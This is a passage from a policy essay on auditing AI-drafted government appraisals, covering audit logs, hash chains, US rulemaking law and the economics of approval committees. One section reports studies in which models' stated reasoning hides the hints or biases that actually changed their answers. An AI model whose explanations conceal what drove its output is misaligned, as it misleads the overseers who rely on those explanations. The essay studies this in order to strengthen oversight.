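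Even the same model may give a different answer when rerun. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, then usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved, and setting it to zero removes most of the variation but not always all of it. The Government Analysis Function wants analysis to be repeatable, but accepts that methods with a random element won't give exactly the same results each time. So if a rerun in 2029 mentions a bus lane, the auditor can't conclude that Hall deleted one in 2026 without checking the saved output.

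Because drafts vary, an analyst can also run the prompt repeatedly and choose the draft they prefer. Suppose one draft in ten puts the bypass's ratio above 1.5. An economist who runs the prompt 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one such draft. If the log contains only the draft the economist used, a reader can't distinguish it from an honest first attempt, so the Eastmere record includes every run. Repeated runs are useful when the committee sees all of them, and Ascher recommends them because disagreement between answers reveals uncertainty that a single answer would hide.

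### Showing that nobody edited the record later

An official with access to the files could delete the finance member's question after the bypass turns out badly. A hash chain makes this kind of editing detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to write a second text that matches. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's code from the entry and the code before it:

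code of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, code of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is the hash function. Suppose the finance member's question is in entry 8 and the decision is in entry 9. If an official deletes the question, entry 8 no longer matches its code. The official can calculate a new code for entry 8, but the code for entry 9 depends on the old one, so entry 9 no longer matches its code either. To hide the edit, the official has to recalculate every code from entry 8 to the end of the log.

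Anyone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the later codes in seconds. The ministry therefore has to send its latest code regularly to an outside body, such as the national audit office. The auditors can later recalculate the chain and compare the result with the code they received. If the two differ, somebody has changed an entry made before that code was sent, although the auditors need a separate copy to see what the entry originally said. The code does not reveal the text, so the ministry can send it without disclosing confidential papers.

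The chain protects entries only after people have made them. No code will be wrong if the committee secretary never minuted the finance member's question, or if an economist ran 19 unused drafts on a private account. If the assurer wrote "checked for overlapping benefits" without doing so, the false statement gets a valid code. To find such omissions and false entries, an auditor has to compare the log with another source, such as the supplier's bills or the recollections of people who attended the meeting.

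### Whether to trust the reasons a model gives

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, in what is called a chain of thought. Saving it records why the AI favoured the bypass only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it includes whatever changed the answer.

Researchers often test this with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. When the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models that anyone can download, and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with people, the rate was 53.9%. An economist who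 mentions in the prompt that the minister wants the bypass is giving the AI a hint of this kind.

By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages in Young's test acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A ministry that saves only the final answers would lose most of these acknowledgments. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

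*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions that look more like government work. Seven models judged hiring, loan and university admission cases in pairs that differed in one detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 3.7 percentage points more loan applications when an added sentence said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable for one applicant but decided that the other's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

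The effect is small and the loan applications were synthetic, but the pattern should worry anyone who reads appraisals. A benefit-cost ratio of 1.3 can be described as "modest but positive" for a bypass the minister likes and "below the usual standard" for one nobody has asked for. An auditor who read only one of these explanations would find it sensible and have no reason to object.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the steps to reach the answer. Models trained to reason are also more faithful than others, though "far from perfect", according to the research review in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). The steps of a long cost calculation are therefore probably worth saving. Saved steps are a weaker guide to why the AI preferred one option or described a risk as minor, since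 it may not have needed them for that.

Asking for better explanations doesn't seem to help much. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested a prompt that told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary when it judged the sentiment of short texts. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but a measure of how much the answers depended on those steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. This was one model on an easy task, but a ministry that orders its tool to justify every paragraph may mostly get longer drafts.

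The ministry should save a model's stated reasons as part of its output, but should not assume they explain it. It can learn more about what influenced the output by changing the prompt. Suppose an economist runs the prompt 20 times with the sentence about the minister's preference and 20 times without it. If the draft recommends the bypass 18 times with the sentence and 9 times without it, the preference influenced the advice, regardless of the reasons stated in the drafts. The economist has to run this test while the model is still available, and the results belong in the audit trail.

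### AI in American rulemaking

American courts often examine how a federal agency reached a decision, which makes rulemaking a good legal test of these records. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain the final rule. A court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

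The news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation was planning to draft such rules with Google's Gemini, citing internal records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. One person at the demonstration recalled that the sample document seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, according to a staff member briefed on it.

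The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led, had a more radical plan to use AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations, according to a leaked 2025 presentation. The deregulation tool SweetREX is part of the same effort. Ascher and Lewis report in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that DOGE allowed 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. At that speed, a reviewer would get through a million comments in less than three hours.

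Neither plan shows what agencies now do routinely. The expected surge in repeals had not happened when Ascher and Lewis wrote, and they quote DOGE's former general counsel saying that human lawyers and policy experts still have "substantial work" to do. But if an agency did adopt a rule after 12 minutes of review, the rule's opponents would want to see what the AI had received and produced.

Whether they have a right to see it is disputed. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher and Lewis argue that they often do. Courts have long required agencies to disclose the critical facts behind a proposed rule and to explain the assumptions and methods of any computer model they rely on. Ascher and Lewis apply this requirement to language models, so that an agency would have to explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used, how it checked the outputs and why it considers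 them reliable. Governing for Impact has tested this approach in a comment on a proposed rule about federal employment, which asked the agency to disclose its prompts and outputs, how staff had used and checked them, and whether outsiders had been involved.

Long-standing law also supports the case against disclosure. Courts normally judge the reasons an agency publishes, regardless of who drafted them. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), they have generally refused to question officials about how they reached their decisions, and a legal privilege protects many internal drafts and discussions. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told lower courts not to invent procedures that the statute does not require. An agency could reasonably argue that a prompt resembles a note to a junior colleague. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, points out in Government Executive's *AI's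 growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to photocopy public comments, cut them up and sort them by hand. The agency could argue that it should not have to publish its instructions to software that does the same job.

Both sides have a point, and the answer probably depends on what the AI did. If an official asked it to shorten a paragraph, the public would learn almost nothing about the rule from the prompt. If the agency relied on it to decide which regulations no statute requires, or to count the comments opposing a proposal, the AI supplied part of the basis for the decision, and its prompt looks much more like the method of a computer model. Ascher concedes that the disclosure rules may not cover every use. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026), Ascher also calls the related argument that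 an agency can't lawfully just approve what a model wrote "untested".

An agency should keep its prompts even if it expects to win this argument, because without them it can't show a judge that, for example, the AI only shortened a paragraph. Outsiders may also have to sue to learn what happened, as they did with the ChatGPT prompts behind the cancelled humanities grants.

Even a fuller record might not satisfy a court. At the panel Government Executive covered, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, said judges may struggle to review a decision if nobody knows how the AI reached its result. Saving the chain of thought won't solve this, because models often leave out what influenced them. A judge needs the agency's own reasons, from an official who can defend them without relying on the model.

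### What a full record costs

If the ministry's economists save three 14-page drafts for each of the 100 appraisals, they produce 4,200 pages, which would take 140 hours to read at two minutes a page. Ascher argues that an agency should produce only as much AI text as people have time to review, and should not use AI for work that takes as long to check as to do. The Department of Transportation's plan to get a draft rule in 20 minutes would quickly strain that limit.

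An audit trail can be useful even if nobody reads all of it. If 20 of the 100 appraisals are flawed and an assurer studies ten complete records at random, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 90%. If the assurer recognises the flaw and traces it to the AI draft, the ministry can search for other appraisals that used the same model and a similar prompt, and check those before it spends the money. It couldn't do this if the drafts were in 100 economists' private folders under uninformative file names.

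Confidentiality limits who can see the record. A prompt about the Eastmere bypass may contain a builder's prices or the road's exact route, which someone could use to buy land and resell it to the government. The Government Analysis Function wants departments to publish lists of their most important models but accepts several reasons for leaving one out, including national security, commercial interests and policy still under development. A department may also leave out a model if people would change their behaviour once they knew about it. These are good reasons to delay publication or restrict access, but they don't justify deleting the record, since auditors can usually read papers that are withheld from the public.

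Officials may also change what they say and write because it is recorded. The finance member might raise the overlap with the chair in the corridor, to avoid embarrassing the assurer in the minutes. An economist worried about seeing the prompt "make the best case for the bypass" in a newspaper might type it on a personal phone, then paste the result into the official tool and ask it to correct the grammar. The official log would be accurate and its hash chain intact, but it would contain only the request to correct the grammar, not the original prompt.

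## What theory says about adding approvers

In the Eastmere appraisal, an economist, an assurer and a committee all missed a double-counted benefit. Economic theory supports adding another approver after such an error if the approvers read carefully and make different mistakes. But if they all rely on the same AI summary, or each expects the others to do the reading, three approvers may stop no more flawed projects than one.

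### One approval, several or all

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two structures for approving projects. In a hierarchy, a project moves up from one reviewer to the next and goes ahead only if all of them approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another, and it goes ahead as soon as anyone approves it. Their 1988 paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which every member reviews every project and a set number must approve it.

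A ministry's chain of signatures is a hierarchy. But if the national roads programme rejects a bypass, the project's sponsors may apply to a regional fund and then a housing fund. Together the three funders form an unplanned polyarchy, since any one of them can approve the bypass. An AI tool makes reapplying easier because it can rewrite the case for each fund in minutes.

One formula covers all three structures:

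h(k, n, p) = the sum, from j = k to j = n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

h is the probability that the organisation accepts a project, n is the number of reviewers, k is the number who must approve, and p is the probability that a given reviewer approves. C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly j reviewers approve. In a hierarchy, k equals n and the formula becomes pⁿ. In a polyarchy, k is 1 and it becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Reviewers have some skill, so p is higher for good projects than for bad ones.

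Of the transport ministry's 100 appraisals, 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. Suppose a reviewer passes a sound appraisal with probability 0.95 and a flawed one with probability 0.4. These rates are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Structure | Sound appraisals passed (of 80) | Flawed appraisals passed (of 20) | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 76.0 | 8.0 | 100 |
| Hierarchy of three | 68.6 | 1.3 | 259 |
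| Committee, two of three must approve | 79.4 | 7.0 | 300 |
| Polyarchy of three | 80.0 | 15.7 | 123 |

The hierarchy stops nearly all the flawed projects but also turns down 11 sound ones. It needs fewer reviews than the committee because later reviewers never see projects that earlier ones rejected, though it usually takes longer. The committee stops slightly more flawed projects than a single reviewer and turns down slightly fewer sound ones, but it takes three times the work. The polyarchy is almost useless as a check, which should concern a ministry where sponsors can take a rejected project to another approver.

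Whether the ministry should require all three approvals or only two depends on the stakes. Unanimity costs it 10.8 more sound projects and stops 5.8 more flawed ones, so it pays only if a flawed project loses at least 1.9 times as much as a sound one gains. Sah and Stiglitz put the general point in terms of a ratio:

β = (1 − α)z₂ / (αz₁)

Here α is the share of good projects, z₁ is the gain from a good one and z₂ is the loss from a bad one. When β is 1, a project picked at random breaks even. The higher β is, the more approvals a committee should require. If the drafting tool got worse and 40 of the 100 appraisals were flawed, requiring unanimity would be worthwhile even if a flawed project lost only 0.7 times as much as a sound one gained.

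When β is low enough, the best rule is to accept every project without review. A single reviewer with these pass rates rejects 4 sound projects along with 12 flawed ones. If a flawed project loses less than a third of what a sound one gains, the ministry would do better without the reviewer, even ignoring the reviewer's salary.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that a refused project is never reconsidered. In a ministry it usually goes back to the analyst, so refusing a sound bypass project may delay it by only a few weeks. This makes unanimity more attractive than the table suggests, at least for projects that can wait.

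### When reviewers share a mistake

Multiplying the three pass rates is valid only if the reviewers' errors are independent. The same condition applies to the best-known argument for group decisions, the jury theorem of the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet (1785). If voters err independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 3 is right 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows.

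Reviewers are independent here if, when an appraisal is flawed, one reviewer missing the flaw doesn't change the probability that the next will miss it too. Independent reviewers can still agree often, because two good reviewers will often see the same flaw and reject the appraisal. A shared source of error, such as an AI summary that goes to every member, breaks this independence.

If all three reviewers judge the appraisals only by the same AI summaries and reach the same verdicts, they all pass the same 8 flawed appraisals. Requiring three signatures then catches no more flawed appraisals than requiring one.

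A milder case is more realistic. Suppose the summary leaves out the flaw in 6 of the 20 flawed appraisals, so every reviewer passes those 6. In the other 14 the flaw is visible, and each reviewer misses it one time in seven. Each reviewer then passes 6 + 2 = 8 flawed appraisals, as before. Three reviewers in series pass 6 + 14 × (1/7)³, or just over 6. Without the shared summary they would have passed 1.3. Ten more reviewers reading the same summary would not bring the number below 6, but one person who opened the traffic data might.

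The ministry could easily overlook this problem. If it tested the reviewers one at a time, each would have the same pass rate of 0.4 as an independent reviewer. To detect the problem, it would have to compare which flawed appraisals each reviewer missed.

Members with different backgrounds are one remedy. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) gives the example of a monetary policy committee whose members focus on different parts of the evidence because their academic expertise differs. But the voting rule has to let one member's knowledge affect the decision. Suppose each of three members independently has a 10% chance of noticing that an appraisal left out a cheap bus lane. If any one of them can block the project, the committee stops it 27% of the time. If two must object, it does so less than 3% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer's 10%. Majority voting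 works well for errors that most members can see, but a veto is better for errors that hardly anyone can see.

### When each reviewer relies on the others

Even reviewers who work from different sources may read less carefully when they know that others will check. If each of three reviewers passes a flawed appraisal with probability 0.75 instead of 0.4, together they pass about 8.4 of 20 flawed appraisals (20 × 0.75³), compared with 8 for one attentive reviewer. Once each reviewer's pass rate exceeds about 0.74, the ministry would stop more flawed projects with one attentive reviewer than with all three.

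Adding approvers can make each reviewer less careful, even if none of them is lazy. Suppose one appraisal in five is flawed, and a reviewer has a 0.75 chance of passing a flawed appraisal after skimming it and a 0.4 chance after reading it carefully. A lone reviewer's careful reading then changes the outcome for 7% of appraisals (0.2 × 0.35). Now suppose three reviewers work at the same time, without knowing each other's views, and all must approve. One reviewer's careful reading changes the outcome only when both colleagues would have passed the flawed appraisal. This reduces the figure to 3.9% if the colleagues skim and to 1.1% if they read carefully. If reviewers think careful reading is worth the time only when it changes at least 5% of outcomes, a lone reviewer will read carefully, but all three members of a group will skim.

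*Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) explains that everyone on a committee benefits from better evidence, but the member who gathers it bears the burden alone. Each member therefore gathers less than would be best for the group, a problem economists call free-riding.

In *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, Persico (2004) asked which voting rule works best when identical members have to pay for their information. The rule has to combine their votes well and give them a reason to become informed. Persico found that a rule close to unanimity can be optimal only if each member's information is accurate enough, regardless of the members' preferences or the cost of information. Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the outcome only if all the others approve. On a committee of 12 where each member recognises a good project 60% of the time, the other 11 all approve it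 in about 0.4% of cases, so each member has little reason to study it. If each member recognises it 95% of the time, the other 11 all approve it in about 57% of cases.

The effect can undo Condorcet's result. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, showed that jurors have less incentive to pay attention in a larger jury, and found examples in which the larger jury reached the right verdict less often. This conclusion depends on identical jurors all behaving the same way. Spencer, Levine and Bag (2006), in *A note on: jury size and the free rider problem*, let the jurors coordinate on who pays attention. Accuracy then rises to a maximum at a certain jury size, and adding more jurors neither raises nor lowers it.

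Other models differ on how much harm a large group does. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada conclude in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good* that a committee must be small to have the best chance of choosing correctly. Li and Suen describe a model by Koriyama and Szentes that also has a best size, but in which exceeding it does relatively little harm. Martinelli (2003) found in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?* that a very large electorate can usually get the right result even though each voter learns almost nothing, provided that the first bits of information take almost no effort to acquire. That condition probably fails for a 14-page appraisal, because a reviewer may need to read for an hour before noticing anything useful.

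Reviewers who sign one after another can also free-ride. Swank and Visser (2008), in *The consequences of endogenizing information for the performance of a sequential decision procedure*, studied two agents who decide in turn on a public project. When the agents have to pay for information, the second no longer simply follows the first, but free-riding replaces this herding. In an earlier version of the work, either agent may effectively make the decision, or both may take part, depending on the circumstances. A ministry that adds a second signature may therefore get a second check, or the checking may just shift from one signer to the other.

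### Stricter rules and harder members

To reduce free-riding, Li and Suen show that a committee inclined to approve should commit in advance to demanding somewhat more evidence than it would want once the evidence is in. Its members then have to work harder to get a good project through. For example, a ministry inclined to approve roads might require a benefit-cost ratio of 1.8 when 1.5 would be enough. It would lose some good roads, and the rule would be hard to keep because everyone involved would want to make an exception for a popular bypass with a ratio of 1.7.

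Another remedy is to appoint people who disagree. In *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, Zhao (2018) found that a more polarised committee acquires more information under a given voting rule. The best committee in Zhao's model requires unanimity and has one moderate member who casts the decisive vote, while the others lean strongly the other way and supply information. This supports putting an environmental group or a sceptical finance official on a multi-stakeholder committee. Such a committee may gather more evidence, but Li and Suen find that members with conflicting interests share less of what they know.

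All these approvers depend heavily on what the project's supporters tell them. Akkar's *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) models a lobbyist who wants a policy adopted whether or not it is good and who can supply evidence at no cost. Committee members can pay for more. Akkar proves that no voting rule does better than letting the most demanding member decide alone. To satisfy that member, the lobbyist provides just enough evidence that she sees no reason to look for her own. Good policies always pass, bad ones pass no more often than under any other rule, and no member spends anything on research.

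This is surprisingly good news for a busy approver, but it depends on the lobbyist's honesty. Akkar's lobbyist may choose which test to run but must publish the result. An economist who runs a prompt 20 times can submit the most favourable draft without disclosing the other 19. Logging every run would bring the ministry closer to Akkar's assumption, if the approver could see the log before signing.

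### Why an approver may sensibly sign without reading

An approver with an undisputed right to refuse can still have little influence over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, real authority belongs to whoever has the information.

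The model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who looks for projects. Several projects look identical at first, and at least one would be very bad for the principal. The principal learns what they are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Both can raise these probabilities by working harder. An informed principal picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite. It is worth cB to her on average, where c is a number above 0 and up to 1 that measures how closely their interests match. (Aghion and Tirole write α for c.) If neither is informed, nothing happens. The principal's expected payoff is

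U = E × B + (1 − E) × e × c × B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her effort.

An uninformed principal who receives a proposal can accept it, refuse it, or pick another project at random. Accepting has a positive expected payoff, cB. Refusing gives her nothing, and picking at random has an expected loss because she may choose the disastrous project. She therefore accepts whatever the agent proposes, which gives him real authority even though she could overrule him at any time.

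In the transport ministry a proposal may lose money, so the test is somewhat harder. Let q be the share of proposals that are sound, G the gain from a sound one and L the loss from a flawed one. An approver who knows nothing else should sign if

q × G > (1 − q) × L

If 80 in 100 appraisals are sound, signing without reading is better than refusing without reading as long as a flawed project loses less than four times what a sound one gains (equivalently, β is below 1).

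If a careful assurer has screened the appraisals and left 76 sound and 8 flawed, the approver can sign without reading them up to a ratio of 9.5. After three careful reviewers, the limit is about 54. The better the earlier checks are, the more reasonable it is for the last approver to treat the signature as a formality. But if the earlier reviewers know that a minister or senior committee will look at the appraisal after them, they also have a reason to be less careful.

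The approver can also choose how much to read. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she increases her effort until its marginal cost, g′(E), equals (1 − ec)B. If her interests closely match the analyst's (c = 0.9) and he is usually well informed (e = 0.9), the return to more effort is 0.19B. If both numbers are 0.5, it is 0.75B. An approver who trusts a good analyst therefore has sound reasons to check less.

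AI weakens one of those reasons. In the model, an agent who has learned nothing admits it, because a random recommendation might hurt him too. But an economist with a drafting tool can submit a polished case for a bypass without knowing much about it, so the approver can no longer assume that someone behind the proposal is informed, even though the drafts look as good as before.

Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to the agent:

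- **Overload.** A principal with many subordinates learns less about each project.
- **Urgency.** The sooner a project will become obsolete, the less time the principal spends investigating it. If she trusts the agent enough, she doesn't check at all.
- **Shared benefits.** If several principals split the gains, each has less reason to investigate, although a larger number of monitors can outweigh this when each can do only a little.

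They see some benefit in this. An agent who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good projects, so a principal may gain by being too busy to interfere. In their model, the best-run organisations keep their principals overloaded. This makes sense for a company that wants new ideas from its divisions, but less sense for a ministry where the analyst's draft comes from a tool that will produce it at the same speed whether or not anyone overrules it.

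An uninformed approver also has a better option than signing or refusing blindly. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider agents who might propose a harmful project. The principal can withhold approval until the agent gives her information that rules this out. The information must be "hard", meaning that she can easily verify it herself. For example, an approver who can't follow a traffic model can still ask for last month's traffic count from the road in question. The AI's written explanation of its reasoning wouldn't qualify, because she can't easily tell whether it is faithful.

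### What the models leave out

The reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model all want the same thing and can refuse a project without penalty. In a ministry, the person who wants the bypass may decide on the approver's next promotion, and an approver who is afraid to refuse adds nothing to a chain of signatures, however carefully she reads. Some models do penalize unpopular votes. In *Similarity of Information and Collective Action*, members of the monetary policy committee are penalized for supporting a rate rise because their votes are public and the public opposes it. But most of the results on committee size and voting rules come from models without politics.

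The prospect of blame could make approvers more careful or less. A named approver who expects to answer to parliament has a reason to read that the free-riding calculation above leaves out. But if 12 people sign, each can blame the other 11. Swank and Visser found that concern for reputation distorts decisions more when information takes effort to acquire, so blame may also lead officials to protect themselves instead of improving the decision. The effect also depends on who is legally responsible for the signature.

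Real committees also have unequal members. *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals* (Persico 2000) reports that the result on unanimity still holds when members differ, but the simple formula for h does not. Suppose one expert passes only 10% of flawed appraisals while two colleagues each pass 75%. The expert alone would let through 2 of the 20. If all three must approve, about 1 gets through. If two approvals are enough, the colleagues regularly outvote the expert and 12 get through. For a ministry with one good traffic modeller, the voting rule matters far more than how many people vote.

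In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers can communicate only a yes or a no. At the Eastmere meeting, the finance member asked whether two benefits overlapped. That question could have been more useful than a vote against if someone had followed it up. Whether members speak openly depends on their interests and perhaps on the voting rule. Li and Suen describe a model by Coughlan in which members tell each other everything before the vote if their aims are identical, but never if their aims are known to differ. In examples by Austen-Smith and Feddersen, where members are unsure of each other's aims, full disclosure is possible under majority rule but not under unanimity. So the veto that protects the one member who noticed the missing bus lane may also make the others less frank. Discussion can also destroy the independence that Condorcet's theorem needs, if the first confident speaker persuades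 everyone else of the same mistake. Members can reduce that risk by writing down their objections before they meet.

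## Who should hold the authority to sign

If three approvers who read the same AI summary stop no more flawed projects than one approver would, a ministry may gain more from choosing the right approver than from adding signatures. The authority could go to a single official, an independent assurer, a committee, an elected body that approves the AI tool in advance, or the team closest to the work. The person who signs does not always count in law as the person who decided, which complicates the choice.

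### One named official

A lone approver can't blame other signatories for missing an error such as double-counted benefits, and so has a stronger reason than a committee member to read the appraisal, or at least to find a trustworthy assurer.

Britain bases its control of public money on this idea. Every central government body must have an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who answers personally to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets accounting officers four standards. Spending must have legal and parliamentary authority (regularity), meet high standards of public conduct (propriety), compare well with the alternatives, including doing nothing (value for money), and be deliverable on time with the resources available (feasibility). Accounting officers must personally approve major projects. They may ask another department to vouch for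 the analysis in writing, but the judgement remains theirs. If the Eastmere bypass turned out to be a waste of money, the accounting officer couldn't pass responsibility to the AI or to whoever vouched for the analysis.

An accounting officer who thinks a proposal fails one of the standards first tries to have it changed. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the officer must ask for a written direction and then follow it "without further ado". The officer sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office and to the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending. The department publishes the direction unless the public interest requires confidentiality. The accounting officer therefore has no veto, but can make the minister take responsibility in public. The AQuA Book has no equivalent step for a rejected analysis.

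A transport case from 2015 shows the procedure working well. The transport secretary wanted to replace the ageing Pacer trains in northern England. Replacing them was poor value for money under Treasury rules, so the secretary formally instructed the department's top official to proceed. The official could stand by the figures, the minister could argue that passengers deserved better trains, and the public could see who had made the decision. The Institute for Government's *One direction* describes most directions as legitimate and as a way to make accountability clearer.

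Other directions result more from haste than from disagreement. In April 2025 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, directed officials to keep British Steel's blast furnaces running. Markson's *British Steel* (2025) reports that the department's top official agreed with the policy but could not give assurance about its value for money or feasibility. Reynolds answered the request for a direction on the day it was made. His letter, *Maintaining operation of British Steel's blast furnaces* (2025), acknowledged these doubts and attributed them to a lack of information about the site. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) reports that the government had spent £377 million on supporting the company by the end of January 2026. The direction made clear who had decided to spend without a full appraisal, but it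 did not improve the appraisal.

In September 2025 the head of UK Export Finance (2025), the government's export credit agency, wrote to the next business secretary, Peter Kyle, to request a direction on support for the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Kyle issued one the following day. The Public Accounts Committee wrote to the agency about it seven weeks later, in its *Letter from the Chair to the Chief Executive of UK Export Finance* (2025). Prime ministers can receive such requests too. In a letter the government published in February 2026, Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's top official, asked the prime minister for a direction on the terms of the Cabinet Secretary's departure, citing propriety and value for money.

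Directions are rare in normal years. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* counts seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, most of the 2020 ones to support businesses. The Institute for Government warned that each direction may get less scrutiny when there are so many, and that some stayed unpublished for months. The published total may also be too low. When the Treasury minister James Murray was asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, he replied in *Ministerial Powers* (2026) that the government does not publish that information.

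This model is weak because it depends on the accounting officer noticing the problem and being willing to object. Officials repeatedly raised concerns about the charity Kids Company from 2002, but didn't insist on a direction until 2015, shortly before it collapsed. An accounting officer who sees only a two-page summary of each appraisal can't object to an overlap that the summary doesn't mention. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this officer has formal authority over the bypass but little real authority.

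Ministers also influence the value-for-money test. HM Treasury's *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026) tells accounting officers to judge value for money against the explicit objectives that ministers set, and for the public finances as a whole. A bus lane is an obvious alternative to a bypass if the minister's objective is less traffic in Eastmere, but it fails by definition if the objective is the bypass itself.

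Defenders of sign-off by a single official can reply that every approver depends on other people's information, and that an official who expects to face MPs alone has the most reason to demand that it be good. This argument is persuasive when the official handles a few large projects, but much less so when there are 100 small ones.

### An independent assurer

An accounting officer works for the minister who wants the bypass. An assurer with a veto would have no reason to hope that the figures favoured the project, and could stop it without anybody's permission. But voters can't remove an assurer, and most appraisals require value judgements as well as arithmetic. An unelected analyst has no special claim to decide how much a quieter town centre is worth, for example.

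The European Commission uses a compromise, a Regulatory Scrutiny Board of Commission officials and outside experts who work on it full time. The Board reviews the impact assessments that Commission departments write for major proposals and gives each a positive opinion, with or without reservations, or a negative one. After a negative opinion, the department must revise and resubmit the assessment. The Commission publishes the opinions once it adopts the proposal.

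The Board's reviewers gave two negative opinions in 2021 on a proposed law that would make large companies check their supply chains for human rights abuses and environmental damage. Under the Commission's working methods at the time, a second negative opinion stopped a proposal unless the vice-president responsible for relations with the other EU institutions allowed it to proceed. The vice-president did, and the Commission adopted the proposal in February 2022, after excluding small and medium-sized companies from its direct scope and weakening the duties on directors. The reviewers couldn't block the law, but their criticism probably helped to narrow it, and companies that opposed it could quote the opinions.

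An easier way to avoid an assurer's review is to submit nothing, as later happened with the same law. In February 2025 the Commission proposed cutting the law back without preparing an impact assessment, citing urgency, so the Board had none to review. A veto would not have helped either, because an assurer can refuse only what it receives. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared this and other urgent proposals.

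Rules can close that gap by making it unlawful to proceed without an opinion, much as Canada requires a published peer review for some automated systems. The transport ministry could sensibly give the assurer a veto on questions that have a right answer, such as whether the same travel time has been counted twice, and have the assurer publish an opinion on everything else. The analyst could then correct the Eastmere figures or explain to the assurer why the benefits don't overlap, but the minister could not overrule the veto.

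Forecasts are easier to hand over completely. The independent Office for Budget Responsibility has produced Britain's official economic and fiscal forecasts since 2010. The chancellor of the exchequer still sets taxes and spending, but can't sign off a more optimistic official forecast to make them look affordable.

### A multi-stakeholder committee

Nobody who handled the Eastmere appraisal thought of a bus lane, but somebody who takes the bus to work might have. A committee that includes passengers, local businesses and environmental groups brings in knowledge that analysts lack, and people may accept a decision more readily if somebody like them had a say. These are good reasons to let a committee advise on decisions, but they give less support for letting it approve them.

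A committee member who asks about buses gives useful advice even if the other 11 members want a road. If the committee votes, that member loses 11 to one, and the ministry can present the result as broad support for the bypass. If the decision must be unanimous, that member could block the bypass, but so could a member who owns a petrol station in the town centre and fears losing trade. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 makes committees of outsiders advisory unless another law or the president provides otherwise, and requires their membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented.

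Whoever picks a committee's members can strongly influence its advice. In 2017 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held agency research grants from serving on its advisory committees, supposedly to protect the committees' independence. The ban removed many academics but did not apply to people who worked for industries the agency regulates. A federal court struck it down in 2020. In the transport ministry, a roads director who chose the committee could appoint a "community representative" who had campaigned for the bypass for years.

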